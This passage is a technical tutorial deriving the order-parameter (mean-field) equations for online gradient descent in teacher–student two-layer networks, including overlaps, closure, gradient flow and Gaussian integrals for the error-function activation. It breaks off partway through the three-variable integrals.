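# Mean-field equations for gradient descent in two-layer networks: the order-parameter method of statistical physics

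## Teacher and student networks and what the method predicts

The order-parameter method, a technique from statistical physics, calculates how the error of a two-layer neural network falls during training by gradient descent. Even a small network has thousands of weights, and every training step moves all of them in a direction that depends on a random example. The method replaces the weights with a few averages over them, called order parameters, much as a physicist describes a gas by its pressure and temperature rather than the positions of its molecules. For a suitable task, the order parameters obey a closed set of ordinary differential equations. Solving these numerically gives the curve of error against training time without training a network.

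The method suits an artificial task in which one network, the student, is trained to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed weights, the teacher. Unlike in a real task, the experimenter knows exactly what there is to learn and can measure how much of it each part of the student has learned.

### The two networks

The input is a list of $N$ numbers $x=(x_1,\dots,x_N)$, each an independent draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher has $M$ hidden units. Unit $n$ has a weight vector $w^*_n$ with $N$ components, forms the weighted sum $\rho_n$ of the inputs (its pre-activation), and passes the result through a fixed function $g$, the activation function. The student has the same build, with $K$ hidden units, weight vectors $w_i$ and pre-activations $\lambda_i$. In the notation of Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient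 descent for two-layer neural networks*, the outputs of teacher and student are

$$\phi^*(x)=\sum_{n=1}^{M} v^*_n\, g(\rho_n),\qquad \phi(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i\, g(\lambda_i),\qquad \rho_n=\frac{w^*_n\cdot x}{\sqrt N},\quad \lambda_i=\frac{w_i\cdot x}{\sqrt N}.$$

The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the size of the pre-activations at about one for any input length. Common choices for $g$ are the error function $\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$, which is a smooth S-shaped curve from $-1$ to $1$, and ReLU, which is $\max(x,0)$.

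Much of the classical work fixes every output weight $v_i$ and $v^*_n$ at 1 and trains only the first layer. This model is called a soft committee machine because all hidden units contribute to the output with equal weight, and their contributions vary smoothly instead of being plus or minus one, as in older committee machines.

The student sees labels $y=\phi^*(x)+\sigma\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is standard normal noise and $\sigma$ is zero if the labels are clean. The quantity to predict is the generalisation error, also called the population loss,

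$$\epsilon_g=\tfrac12\big\langle(\phi(x)-\phi^*(x))^2\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over all inputs. With $K=M$ the student can copy the teacher exactly. With $K<M$ it has too few units, and with $K>M$ it has units to spare. Papers on this subject use "overparameterised" for the case $K>M$, which is not what most practitioners mean by the word: they compare the number of weights with the number of training examples. Goldt and colleagues defend the comparison with the teacher as the cleaner one, since it refers to the complexity of the function that the student has to learn.

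### One new example at every step

In online learning the experimenter draws a new example for every step, uses it once and throws it away. The step itself is ordinary gradient descent on the squared error of that one example,

$$w_i\;\leftarrow\; w_i-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\,v_i\,g'(\lambda_i)\,\Delta\,x,\qquad \Delta=\phi(x)-y,$$

with learning rate $\eta$. Other names for the procedure are one-pass or online stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

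Before the update, the student's weights depend on earlier examples only. The new example is therefore as foreign to them as any example from a test set, and averaging its loss over everything the experimenter might have drawn, at fixed weights, gives

$$\big\langle\tfrac12\Delta^2\big\rangle=\epsilon_g+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

So the loss on each new example, measured before the update, is an unbiased sample of the population loss, plus a constant if the labels are noisy. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) accordingly treats a fresh online minibatch and a held-out data point as instances of the same thing. The loss on the same example after the update would be too low, because the update moves the weights to reduce it.

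One sample gives a poor estimate of the generalisation error, because if $\Delta$ is roughly Gaussian, $\tfrac12\Delta^2$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$ times its mean. Averaging over 200 consecutive steps reduces the scatter to about a tenth of the mean. The student changes slowly during these steps, since the quantities that determine its error shift by an amount of order $1/N$ per step. Training time is therefore naturally measured by $\alpha$, the number of examples seen divided by $N$. For $N=784$, the value in the simulations of Goldt and colleagues, 200 steps advance $\alpha$ by only about a quarter. A training-loss curve smoothed over a window much longer than one step and much shorter than $N$ steps thus coincides with the generalisation-error curve, up to the constant $\sigma^2/2$, so a theory that predicts one also predicts the other.

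The same reasoning applies to the gradient. Bengio, in *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012), points out that an online learner performs stochastic gradient descent on its generalisation error, because the gradient from a new example is an unbiased estimate of that error's gradient.

None of this holds when examples are reused. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) reports on image classifiers that pass over the small CIFAR datasets many times, with the first repetition after 0.5% of training. They end with training losses of order $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, nearly a perfect fit, and the small-batch runs with the highest training loss reach the lowest test loss. In large language model pretraining, by contrast, each batch consists of text that the model has not yet seen. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) make the same comparison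 in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*. They describe online learning as only an approximation for image classification but close to current practice for language models, which use most of their inputs once or twice.

Gradient flow is a further idealisation in which the weights move continuously down the slope of the population loss, with no sampling of examples. Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, write each online step as a step along the population gradient plus a random error with mean zero. As $\eta$ shrinks, the student needs on the order of $1/\eta$ examples to travel the same distance, so the errors average out and online learning turns into gradient flow. At a fixed learning rate, even with infinitely long inputs, the errors leave a term proportional to $\eta^2$ in the equations.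 This term can keep the loss above zero indefinitely on a task that gradient flow would learn perfectly.

### The overlaps

The student's output depends on the input only through its $K$ pre-activations, and the teacher's output only through its $M$. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so the $K+M$ of them together follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Covariances determine such a distribution completely, and they are easy to work out. Since $\langle x_r x_s\rangle$ is 1 for $r=s$ and 0 otherwise, the covariance of two pre-activations is the inner product of their weight vectors divided by $N$:

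$$Q_{ik}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{N},\qquad R_{in}=\frac{w_i\cdot w^*_n}{N},\qquad T_{nm}=\frac{w^*_n\cdot w^*_m}{N}.$$

These are the overlaps, or order parameters: $Q$ between student units, $R$ between student and teacher units, $T$ between teacher units. The teacher never changes, so $T$ is constant. For the soft committee machine the generalisation error becomes

$$\epsilon_g=\tfrac12\sum_{i,k}\langle g(\lambda_i)g(\lambda_k)\rangle-\sum_{i,n}\langle g(\lambda_i)g(\rho_n)\rangle+\tfrac12\sum_{n,m}\langle g(\rho_n)g(\rho_m)\rangle .$$

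Every average in it involves at most two Gaussian variables and so depends only on their variances and covariance, which are all overlaps. The $N$-dimensional integral therefore reduces to a sum of two-dimensional integrals.

Take $K=M=2$. The student has $2N$ first-layer weights, 1,568 of them for $N=784$, and its overlaps are

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}Q_{11}&Q_{12}\\Q_{12}&Q_{22}\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}R_{11}&R_{12}\\R_{21}&R_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

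$Q$ is symmetric and has three distinct entries, and $R$ has four, so seven numbers replace the student's 1,568 weights. In general the count is $K(K+1)/2+KM$, which does not depend on $N$. The diagonal entry $Q_{11}$ is the squared length of the first student vector divided by $N$. The cosine of the angle between the two student vectors is $Q_{12}/\sqrt{Q_{11}Q_{22}}$, and the cosine of the angle between student unit 1 and teacher unit 2 is $R_{12}/\sqrt{Q_{11}T_{22}}$. If the student's weights start as independent standard normal numbers, $Q_{11}$ and $Q_{22}$ begin close to 1, while $Q_{12}$ and all four entries of $R$ have a typical initial size of $1/\sqrt N$, about 0.04 here, so the directions of the student's vectors are at first almost unrelated to those of the teacher's.

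At the other end of training, the student copies the teacher perfectly when $R=T$ and $Q=T$. Both equations are needed. If we know only that $R=T$, each student vector equals the corresponding teacher vector plus, possibly, a remainder perpendicular to every teacher vector, which adds error. The equation $Q=T$ rules out this remainder, because it would make the student vectors too long. If we know only that $Q=T$, the student vectors have the right lengths and the right angles to one another, but together they may point anywhere in the input space, even perpendicular to the teacher vectors. With both equations, the squared distance between student unit $i$ and teacher unit $i$, divided by $N$, is $Q_{ii}-2R_{ii}+T_{ii}=0$.

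The numbering of the units is arbitrary, so for a teacher with perpendicular vectors of unit overlap the student is just as perfect with

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{as with}\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A linear activation shows how much depends on $g$. For $g(x)=x$ each average in the error is simply an overlap, and the error for $K=M=2$ is

$$\tfrac12(Q_{11}+2Q_{12}+Q_{22})-(R_{11}+R_{12}+R_{21}+R_{22})+\tfrac12(T_{11}+2T_{12}+T_{22}).$$

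With a linear activation, only the sum of the two student vectors affects the error, so the student can reach zero error without either of its units resembling a teacher unit. With the error function as the activation, the individual entries of $R$ also matter, as does which student unit matches which teacher unit.

The equations of motion are closed, meaning that the rates of change of the overlaps depend only on the overlaps and the output weights. Given $T$, the learning rate, the noise level and the starting values, the equations therefore determine the whole course of learning. Saad and Solla solved them for $K=M=3$ and $\eta=0.1$ in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*. The error drops quickly at first, then hardly falls during a long plateau because all student units resemble all teacher units equally. Eventually each student unit aligns with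 a different teacher unit, a stage called specialisation, and the error goes to zero. The method predicts both the order and the timing of these stages.

For online learning, the prediction is exact only as $N$ goes to infinity, where the random parts of the many small steps cancel. Gradient flow does not need this limit. Arnaboldi and colleagues show that, for Gaussian inputs, two gradient-flow runs with the same starting overlaps follow the same path whatever the input dimension. Input dimension still matters because random starting weights give student–teacher overlaps of size $1/\sqrt N$, and smaller starting overlaps can delay learning.

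### Two theories under the name "mean-field"

Physicists have long called theories of this type mean-field theories, and *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) still uses the term for the equations for the overlaps. Zhou and colleagues (2026) reserve "mean-field regime" for a different theory. Both theories concern "large" two-layer networks, but they differ in which number goes to infinity. In the order-parameter method it is the input dimension $N$, with $K$ and $M$ fixed.

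The other mean-field theory considers a large number of hidden units. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) divide the output by this number, which they write as $N$, and treat each unit as a particle whose position is its weight vector. The loss depends only on how the particles are distributed. As their number grows and the step size shrinks, the density of particles follows a partial differential equation in which each particle's motion depends on the labels and on the average effect of all the others, the "mean field". The approximation is good when the hidden units far outnumber the parameters of a single unit, which has at least as many parameters as there are input components. The classical method instead needs the input components to far outnumber the hidden units.

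The wide-layer theory does not require Gaussian inputs, and it yields general proofs that training converges. But its unknown is a density over a space with at least as many dimensions as the input, which makes it hard to solve unless the task has some symmetry. Goldt and colleagues stayed with few hidden units because it is hard to say how much larger a student is than its teacher when the hidden layer is infinite. Arnaboldi and colleagues recover both the wide-layer theory and the theory for few hidden units from the same equations for the overlaps, by taking different limits. Neither theory, as it stands, covers hidden layers that grow in proportion to the input dimension.

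### From 1995 to 2026

The classical equations date from 1995. In *Learning by on-line gradient descent*, Biehl and Schwarze (1995) derived deterministic equations for the order parameters of a single-layer network and of committee machines with fixed output weights, and noticed that symmetries among hidden units affect learning. Saad and Solla then solved the soft committee machine for any $K$ and $M$, and in their short companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, they credit Biehl and Schwarze with the online approach. Riegler and Biehl, also in 1995, let the output weights learn too. Interest in the method revived in 2019, when Goldt and colleagues proved that the equations are correct in the limit of large $N$ for smooth, bounded activation functions, and used them to study students larger than their teachers. ICLR Blogposts' *A primer on analytical learning dynamics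 of nonlinear neural networks* (2025) is a tutorial with code. In 2026, Huang and colleagues applied the equations to the local minima of ReLU networks, and Mori and Weber applied them to convolutional networks in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) applies them to students with a quadratic activation function. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) uses them to study training one network on the outputs of another, and *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026) uses them to study the choice of which examples to learn from.

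## How the overlaps evolve: deriving the equations

One step of online learning adds a multiple of the current input to each student vector. The inner products of the new student vectors with one another and with the teacher vectors are the new overlaps. Averaging the changes in the overlaps over the input gives differential equations. The derivation below has five steps and covers a student whose layers are both trained on noisy labels. For the soft committee machine, every output weight is fixed at 1, so the equation for the output weights is not needed.

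The signs depend on the definition of the error. From here on, the error is the teacher's output minus the student's, as in Saad and Solla:

$$e=\phi^*(x)-\phi(x)=\sum_{m} v^*_m\,g(\rho_m)-\sum_{j} v_j\,g(\lambda_j).$$

A positive error means that the student's output is too low. The label exceeds the student's output by $y-\phi(x)=e+\sigma\zeta$, which is $-\Delta$ in the notation used so far, so the updates of the two layers are

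$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\,v_i\,g'(\lambda_i)\,(e+\sigma\zeta)\,x,\qquad v_i\leftarrow v_i+\frac{\eta_v}{N}\,g(\lambda_i)\,(e+\sigma\zeta).$$

The output weights have their own learning rate $\eta_v$, and the factor $1/N$ makes them change on the same time scale as the overlaps. The indices $i,j,k,l$ always refer to student units, and $n,m$ to teacher units.

### Step 1: the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian

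As the previous section showed, the pre-activations have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and the overlaps are its covariances. The covariance matrix of $(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K,\rho_1,\dots,\rho_M)$ is therefore

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}Q&R\\R^{\top}&T\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is true for every $N$, provided that the input is independent of the weights. A new example at every step guarantees that.

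Some values of $Q$ and $R$ are impossible, because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. With one unit in each network, for instance, $R^2$ cannot exceed $QT$. An arbitrary change to $Q$ and $R$ may therefore correspond to no set of weight vectors, so Huang and colleagues test the stability of a stationary point by perturbing the weights and recomputing the overlaps.

### Step 2: the loss is a function of the overlaps

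Write $I_2(a,b)=\langle g(a)g(b)\rangle$ for two pre-activations $a$ and $b$. With output weights included, the formula for the generalisation error becomes

$$\epsilon_g=\tfrac12\sum_{i,k}v_iv_k\,I_2(i,k)+\tfrac12\sum_{n,m}v^*_nv^*_m\,I_2(n,m)-\sum_{i,n}v_iv^*_n\,I_2(i,n).$$

Here $I_2(i,n)$ is short for $I_2(\lambda_i,\rho_n)$, an average over two Gaussian variables with variances $Q_{ii}$ and $T_{nn}$ and covariance $R_{in}$. We still need to find how the overlaps and output weights change.

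### Step 3: the student–teacher overlaps

Take the inner product of the first-layer update with $w^*_n$ and divide by $N$. By the definition of the pre-activation, $x\cdot w^*_n=\sqrt N\,\rho_n$, so

$$R_{in}\leftarrow R_{in}+\frac{\eta}{N}\,v_i\,g'(\lambda_i)\,(e+\sigma\zeta)\,\rho_n .$$

The $N$ components of the input no longer appear, and only pre-activations remain. For a unit with a positive output weight, $R_{in}$ grows if the error tends to have the same sign as $\rho_n$ on inputs where $g'(\lambda_i)$ is large, that is, where the unit's output is most sensitive to its weights.

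### Step 4: the student–student overlaps

Both vectors in $w_i\cdot w_k/N$ change in the same step. Multiplying out the two updated vectors gives

$$Q_{ik}\leftarrow Q_{ik}+\frac{\eta}{N}(e+\sigma\zeta)\big[v_ig'(\lambda_i)\lambda_k+v_kg'(\lambda_k)\lambda_i\big]+\frac{\eta^2}{N}\,v_iv_k\,g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)\,(e+\sigma\zeta)^2\,\frac{|x|^2}{N}.$$

The bracket comes from multiplying the change in one vector by the old value of the other, and the last term comes from multiplying the two changes together. We have to keep the last term, although ordinary calculus drops products of two small changes, because both changes are multiples of the same long vector $x$. The squared length of $x$ is a sum of $N$ squared standard normal numbers, with mean $N$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2N}$. The ratio $|x|^2/N$ is therefore $1\pm\sqrt{2/N}$, or about $1\pm0.05$ at $N=784$, and it tends to 1 as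 $N$ grows. This makes the last term of order $\eta^2/N$, which is the same order in $N$ as the linear terms.

The reason is geometric. Of the $N$ directions in the input space, at most $K+M$ affect the output of either network, so almost all of each update is perpendicular to those directions. One update has a length of order $\eta$, but its component along a teacher vector is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt N$. These small components have an average with a definite sign, so over $N$ steps they add up and carry the student vector a distance of order $\sqrt N$. The perpendicular parts point in random directions, so they form a random walk, which also covers a distance of order $\sqrt N$ in $N$ steps. Both effects matter because the weight vectors themselves have lengths of about $\sqrt N$.

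The random walk makes the student vectors longer without bringing them closer to the teacher's. Saad and Solla found this excess length in their solution for $K=M=3$. During the plateau, the overlaps between different student units are 0.2, as the equations without the squared term predict. Those equations also predict 0.2 for the squared lengths $Q_{ii}$, but the values in the solution are higher, and the gap widens as the learning rate increases. The equation for $R$ has no squared term because the teacher's vectors do not move.

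### Step 5: averaging and rescaling time

Each step advances the training time $\alpha$ by $1/N$, so a short interval $\delta\alpha$ contains $N\delta\alpha$ steps. The overlaps change by an amount of order $\delta\alpha$ during this interval, so every example acts on nearly the same overlaps, and the total change is close to the number of steps times the average change per step. The random deviations from this average are independent and of order $1/N$ per step, so they add up to about $\sqrt{\delta\alpha/N}$. As $N$ goes to infinity, this sum becomes negligible compared with $\delta\alpha$, and the difference equations for the overlaps become differential equations.

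The label noise $\zeta$ is independent of the input and has mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging removes it from the linear terms and turns $(e+\sigma\zeta)^2$ into $e^2+\sigma^2$. The result is

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta v_i\langle e\,g'(\lambda_i)\rho_n\rangle,\qquad \frac{dv_i}{d\alpha}=\eta_v\langle e\,g(\lambda_i)\rangle,$$

$$\frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha}=\eta v_i\langle e\,g'(\lambda_i)\lambda_k\rangle+\eta v_k\langle e\,g'(\lambda_k)\lambda_i\rangle+\eta^2v_iv_k\big\langle (e^2+\sigma^2)\,g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)\big\rangle .$$

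### The equations in full

The error $e$ is a sum over units, so each average splits into standard pieces. Besides $I_2$, the equations contain three more types of Gaussian average:

| Average | Definition | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| $I_2(a,b)$ | $\langle g(a)\,g(b)\rangle$ | loss and output weights |
| $I_3(a,b,c)$ | $\langle g'(a)\,b\,g(c)\rangle$ | terms linear in $\eta$ |
| $I_4(a,b,c,d)$ | $\langle g'(a)\,g'(b)\,g(c)\,g(d)\rangle$ | squared term, from the error |
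| $J_2(a,b)$ | $\langle g'(a)\,g'(b)\rangle$ | squared term, from label noise |

With these, the equations of motion are

$$\frac{dR_{in}}{d\alpha}=\eta v_i\Big[\sum_m v^*_mI_3(i,n,m)-\sum_j v_jI_3(i,n,j)\Big],$$

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{dQ_{ik}}{d\alpha}={}&\eta v_i\Big[\sum_m v^*_mI_3(i,k,m)-\sum_j v_jI_3(i,k,j)\Big]\\&+\eta v_k\Big[\sum_m v^*_mI_3(k,i,m)-\sum_j v_jI_3(k,i,j)\Big]\\&+\eta^2v_iv_k\Big[\sum_{n,m}v^*_nv^*_mI_4(i,k,n,m)-2\sum_{j,n}v_jv^*_nI_4(i,k,j,n)\\&\qquad\qquad+\sum_{j,l}v_jv_lI_4(i,k,j,l)+\sigma^2J_2(i,k)\Big],\end{aligned}$$

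$$\frac{dv_i}{d\alpha}=\eta_v\Big[\sum_n v^*_nI_2(i,n)-\sum_j v_jI_2(i,j)\Big].$$

For the error function and for polynomials, all four averages have closed forms. For ReLU, the averages $I_2$, $I_3$ and $J_2$ have closed forms, but $I_4$ generally does not, because it contains the probability that four correlated Gaussian variables are all positive. The next two sections derive the formulas.

Label noise appears only in the term $\sigma^2J_2$, which is multiplied by $\eta^2$. In *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) compared learning curves for teachers with different amounts of noise. The curves coincided until the end of the plateau because, they argue, a term quadratic in the learning rate takes longer to build up. They also include weight decay, which multiplies every first-layer weight by $1-\kappa/N$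 at each step. This adds $-\kappa R_{in}$ to the equation for $R$ and $-2\kappa Q_{ik}$ to the equation for $Q$, and needs no new averages.

### A check with one linear unit

The simplest case is $K=M=1$ with $g(x)=x$, output weights fixed at 1 and $T=1$. Then $e=\rho-\lambda$, $g'=1$, and the averages are plain overlaps:

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\eta(1-R),\qquad \frac{dQ}{d\alpha}=2\eta(R-Q)+\eta^2(1-2R+Q+\sigma^2).$$

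The loss is $\epsilon_g=\tfrac12(1-2R+Q)$, and combining the two equations gives

$$\frac{d\epsilon_g}{d\alpha}=-(2\eta-\eta^2)\,\epsilon_g+\tfrac12\eta^2\sigma^2 .$$

Because of the squared term, the loss decays fastest at $\eta=1$ and grows when $\eta>2$. Without that term, it would decay at rate $2\eta$ for any learning rate. Noisy labels leave a final error of $\eta\sigma^2/(4-2\eta)$, which agrees with Goldt and colleagues' formula for linear students when there is one hidden unit.

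The example also reveals a wrong sign in the main text of *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, which defines the error as student minus teacher but gives the terms linear in the learning rate a plus sign. Taken literally, this yields $dR/d\alpha=\eta(R-1)$, so a student that starts near $R=0$ moves away from the teacher. The same equations also add a $\sigma^2$ term, although their error already contains the noise.

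Two further errors matter when programming the equations. The supplement to that paper has the right signs, but its equation for $Q$ contains $I_3(i,j,k)$ instead of $I_3(k,i,j)$. The appendix of *Generalisation dynamics of online learning* has the correct order. *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* (Gheissari and Jagannath, 2025) prints the squared term with a minus sign. The sign should be positive, because for $i=k$ the term is the average of a square and can only lengthen a student vector. Huang and colleagues define the error as student minus teacher in their appendix, and their signs are consistent.

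### Closure, and why it needs Gaussian pre-activations

Every average on the right-hand side involves at most four pre-activations, whose covariances are entries of $C$. Given the output weights and the fixed quantities $T$, $v^*$, $\eta$, $\eta_v$ and $\sigma$, the current values of $Q$ and $R$ therefore determine their own rates of change. No other property of the weights, such as the size of an individual weight or a sum of products of three weights, affects these rates. The equations are closed in this sense, so a solver can start from the initial overlaps and step forward without returning to the weights.

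The overlaps obey $K^2+KM$ equations, one for each pair of indices. The symmetry $Q_{ik}=Q_{ki}$ reduces these to $K(K+1)/2+KM$, and training the output weights adds $K$ more. The networks with $K=M=17$ that Huang and colleagues studied have 578 overlap equations before symmetry and 442 after. Evaluating the right-hand sides for these networks takes many more averages. The linear terms need $K(K+M)^2$ values of $I_3$, or 19,652, and the squared term needs $K^2(K+M)^2$ values of $I_4$, or 334,084. Closed forms for the averages, where they exist, therefore greatly reduce the computation.

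The equations for richer models close in the same way but involve more overlaps or more output weights. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) derives the equations for networks with two outputs, where two sets of output weights evolve alongside the overlaps. Mori and Weber add position indices to the overlaps for students that apply a separate filter at each position of the input.

Closure relies on the fact that the covariances of zero-mean Gaussian variables determine their whole distribution. Suppose instead that each input component is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The mean is still 0 and the variance 1, so the covariance of two pre-activations is still an overlap. However, two weight vectors with the same overlap $Q=1$ can now give different distributions. If all weights are 1, the pre-activation is nearly normal, with $\langle\lambda^4\rangle=3-2/N$. If one weight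 is $\sqrt N$ and the rest are zero, then $\lambda=\pm1$ and $\langle\lambda^4\rangle=1$. For the activation $g(x)=x^2$, the average $I_2(\lambda,\lambda)$ is $\langle\lambda^4\rangle$, so the two students have different losses and different rates of change, and no equation in $Q$ and $R$ alone can describe both.

The first weight vector in this example also shows how the equations can stay closed. When no small group of weights dominates, the central limit theorem makes the pre-activations almost Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the individual inputs. Goldt and colleagues remark in a footnote that their large-$N$ results also apply to inputs of $\pm1$, and Gheissari and Jagannath prove a general result of this kind. Their theorem covers inputs with independent components, a finite number of moments and the same mean and variance as the Gaussian ones. The loss must have three continuous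 derivatives, which allows error-function activations but excludes ReLU. The initial student vectors and the teacher's vectors must be spread over many coordinates, as independent random weights are.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that, for weight vectors scaled to length one, the gap between a true average and its Gaussian value is at most proportional to the sum of the cubed absolute values of the weights. This sum is $1/\sqrt N$ for equal weights and 1 for a vector along a single coordinate. The second, which takes most of the work, shows that training does not concentrate the weights on a few coordinates within a number of steps proportional to $N$. The initial weights do need to be spread out, since Gheissari and Jagannath also give an example in which students that start along coordinate axes follow different equations for Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs. The example is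 phase retrieval, which means recovering a vector from the squares of its inner products with random inputs.

Even for well-spread weights, the agreement is limited near a stationary point of the equations. The average rates vanish there, so deviations of order $1/\sqrt N$ are no longer negligible, and they can depend on the third moment of the inputs. Randomly initialised student–teacher overlaps are also of order $1/\sqrt N$. Zero overlap is often a stationary point, and the earliest phase of learning can then depend on details of the inputs that have no influence later.

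### Gradient flow and stochastic gradient descent at finite N

Gradient flow replaces each random update by its average and lets the weights move continuously:

$$\frac{dw_i}{d\alpha}=\eta\sqrt N\,v_i\,\langle e\,g'(\lambda_i)\,x\rangle .$$

Multiplying by $w^*_n/N$ gives the same equation for $R$ as before. For $Q$, the product rule gives only the two linear terms, because the product of two infinitesimal changes vanishes. This removes the squared term and, with it, the label noise. The calculation never assumes that $N$ is large. For Gaussian inputs, the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian, the averages are exact, and no random fluctuations have to cancel, so the equations are equally valid for any $N$.

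The gradient-flow equations are also the limit of the full ones for small learning rates. Measure time by $t=\eta\alpha$, and set $\eta_v=\eta$. All the linear terms lose their factor $\eta$, while the squared term keeps one:

$$\frac{dQ_{ik}}{dt}=v_i\langle e\,g'(\lambda_i)\lambda_k\rangle+v_k\langle e\,g'(\lambda_k)\lambda_i\rangle+\eta\,v_iv_k\big\langle(e^2+\sigma^2)g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)\big\rangle .$$

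As $\eta$ goes to zero, the last term disappears. Gheissari and Jagannath describe the same transition for weight vectors of length one, where the step size corresponds to $\eta/N$. Step sizes much smaller than $1/N$ give gradient flow, and the squared term appears once the step size is of order $1/N$.

Arnaboldi and colleagues identify the squared term with the variance of the single-example gradient. The average gradient contributes almost nothing to this term. The part of the input perpendicular to the student's and teacher's vectors is independent of all pre-activations and averages to zero, so the average gradient lies in the space those vectors span. Its square would change $Q$ by an amount of order $1/N^2$ per step, $N$ times less than the squared term does. Averaging the gradient over a batch of $B$ new examples should therefore divide the squared term by about $B$. Simulations by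 Goldt and colleagues partly agree with this. Larger batches lowered the final error up to a size of roughly 100 examples, but beyond that the error stayed about constant, which division by $B$ does not explain.

Saad and Solla removed the squared term from their equations and still found that a small difference between student–teacher overlaps grows until the student leaves the plateau. Specialisation can therefore occur without the term, although Goldt and colleagues warn against dropping it even at small learning rates because they attribute specialisation to terms quadratic in $\eta$. As the linear example shows, the term is necessary for capturing the effect of label noise and for finding the largest usable learning rate.

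Stochastic gradient descent is random at finite $N$, but one can still follow the overlaps without knowing the weights. The updates in steps 3 and 4 depend on the input only through the $K+M$ pre-activations and $|x|^2$. If the student's and teacher's vectors are linearly independent, $|x|^2$ is the sum of a part that the pre-activations determine and an independent sum of $N-K-M$ squared standard normal numbers. The distribution of the next overlaps therefore depends only on the current overlaps, the output weights and $N$. One could simulate training a network with a million inputs by drawing the pre-activations, one random squared length and the label noise at each step. Arnaboldi and colleagues stress that the update equations for the overlaps are exact up to this point.

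The derivation requires a limit only to replace this random process with deterministic equations. Over a fixed time $t$ there are $Nt/\eta$ steps, each with a random part of order $\eta/N$, so the overlaps scatter around the solution by about $\sqrt{\eta t/N}$, as long as the equations do not amplify small differences. This scatter is small when $N$ is large, at any fixed learning rate for which training is stable. For smooth, bounded activation functions, Goldt and colleagues prove a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. A smaller, systematic error arises because $|x|^2$ is not quite independent of the pre-activations. In the linear example, this dependence multiplies the $e^2$ part of the squared term by $1+2/N$, a correction of about 0.26% at $N=784$.

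## Gaussian integrals for the error function and polynomials

The need for closed forms explains the choice of activation function in the classical papers. Saad and Solla took $g(x)=\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$, whose derivative is a Gaussian:

$$g'(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-x^2/2}.$$

Multiplying a Gaussian density by $g'$ gives another Gaussian density, up to a constant, so factors of $g'$ only change the covariances of the variables. The remaining average contains at most two factors of $g$ and equals an arcsine.

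In the formulas below, the subscripts of $C$ refer to the arguments of an average by position. For example, $I_3(i,n,m)$ has $C_{11}=Q_{ii}$, $C_{12}=R_{in}$, $C_{13}=R_{im}$ and $C_{23}=T_{nm}$.

### Two variables: J2 and I2

The density of two pre-activations $z=(a,b)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\tfrac12 z^\top C^{-1}z)$, and the product $g'(a)g'(b)$ equals $\tfrac2\pi\exp(-\tfrac12 z^\top z)$. The exponents add, so $C^{-1}$ becomes $C^{-1}+I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The standard formula for a Gaussian integral then gives

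$$J_2=\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(I+C)}}=\frac2\pi\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+C_{11})(1+C_{22})-C_{12}^2}}.$$

To find $I_2=\langle g(a)g(b)\rangle$, differentiate it with respect to the covariance $C_{12}$ at fixed variances. The density $p$ of two Gaussian variables satisfies $\partial p/\partial C_{12}=\partial^2p/\partial a\,\partial b$, and two integrations by parts move the derivatives from $p$ to the functions it multiplies. Hence

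$$\frac{\partial I_2}{\partial C_{12}}=\langle g'(a)g'(b)\rangle=J_2 .$$

At $C_{12}=0$ the variables are independent, and $I_2$ vanishes because $g$ is an odd function. Integrating $J_2$ from there gives

$$I_2=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{C_{12}}{\sqrt{(1+C_{11})(1+C_{22})}} .$$

When both variances are one and the correlation is full, $a=b$ and the formula gives $\tfrac2\pi\arcsin\tfrac12=\tfrac13$. This is correct because $\mathrm{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$ is twice the cumulative normal distribution minus one, so it turns a standard normal variable into a uniform one between $-1$ and $1$, whose mean square is $\tfrac13$.

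Equation S27 in the supplement of Goldt and colleagues fails this check because its prefactor is misprinted as $1/\pi$, which would give $\tfrac16$. Their formula for the loss is still correct. Their closing list of integrals defines $I_2$ with an extra factor of $\tfrac12$, which accounts for the $1/\pi$, but it also has $c_{12}$ under the square root instead of $c_{22}$. Using the $1/\pi$ in the equation for the output weights would make them learn at half the intended rate, because every term in that equation is an $I_2$.

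### Three and four variables: I3 and I4

$I_3=\langle g'(a)\,b\,g(c)\rangle$ contains a bare factor $b$, which integration by parts removes. For zero-mean Gaussian variables,

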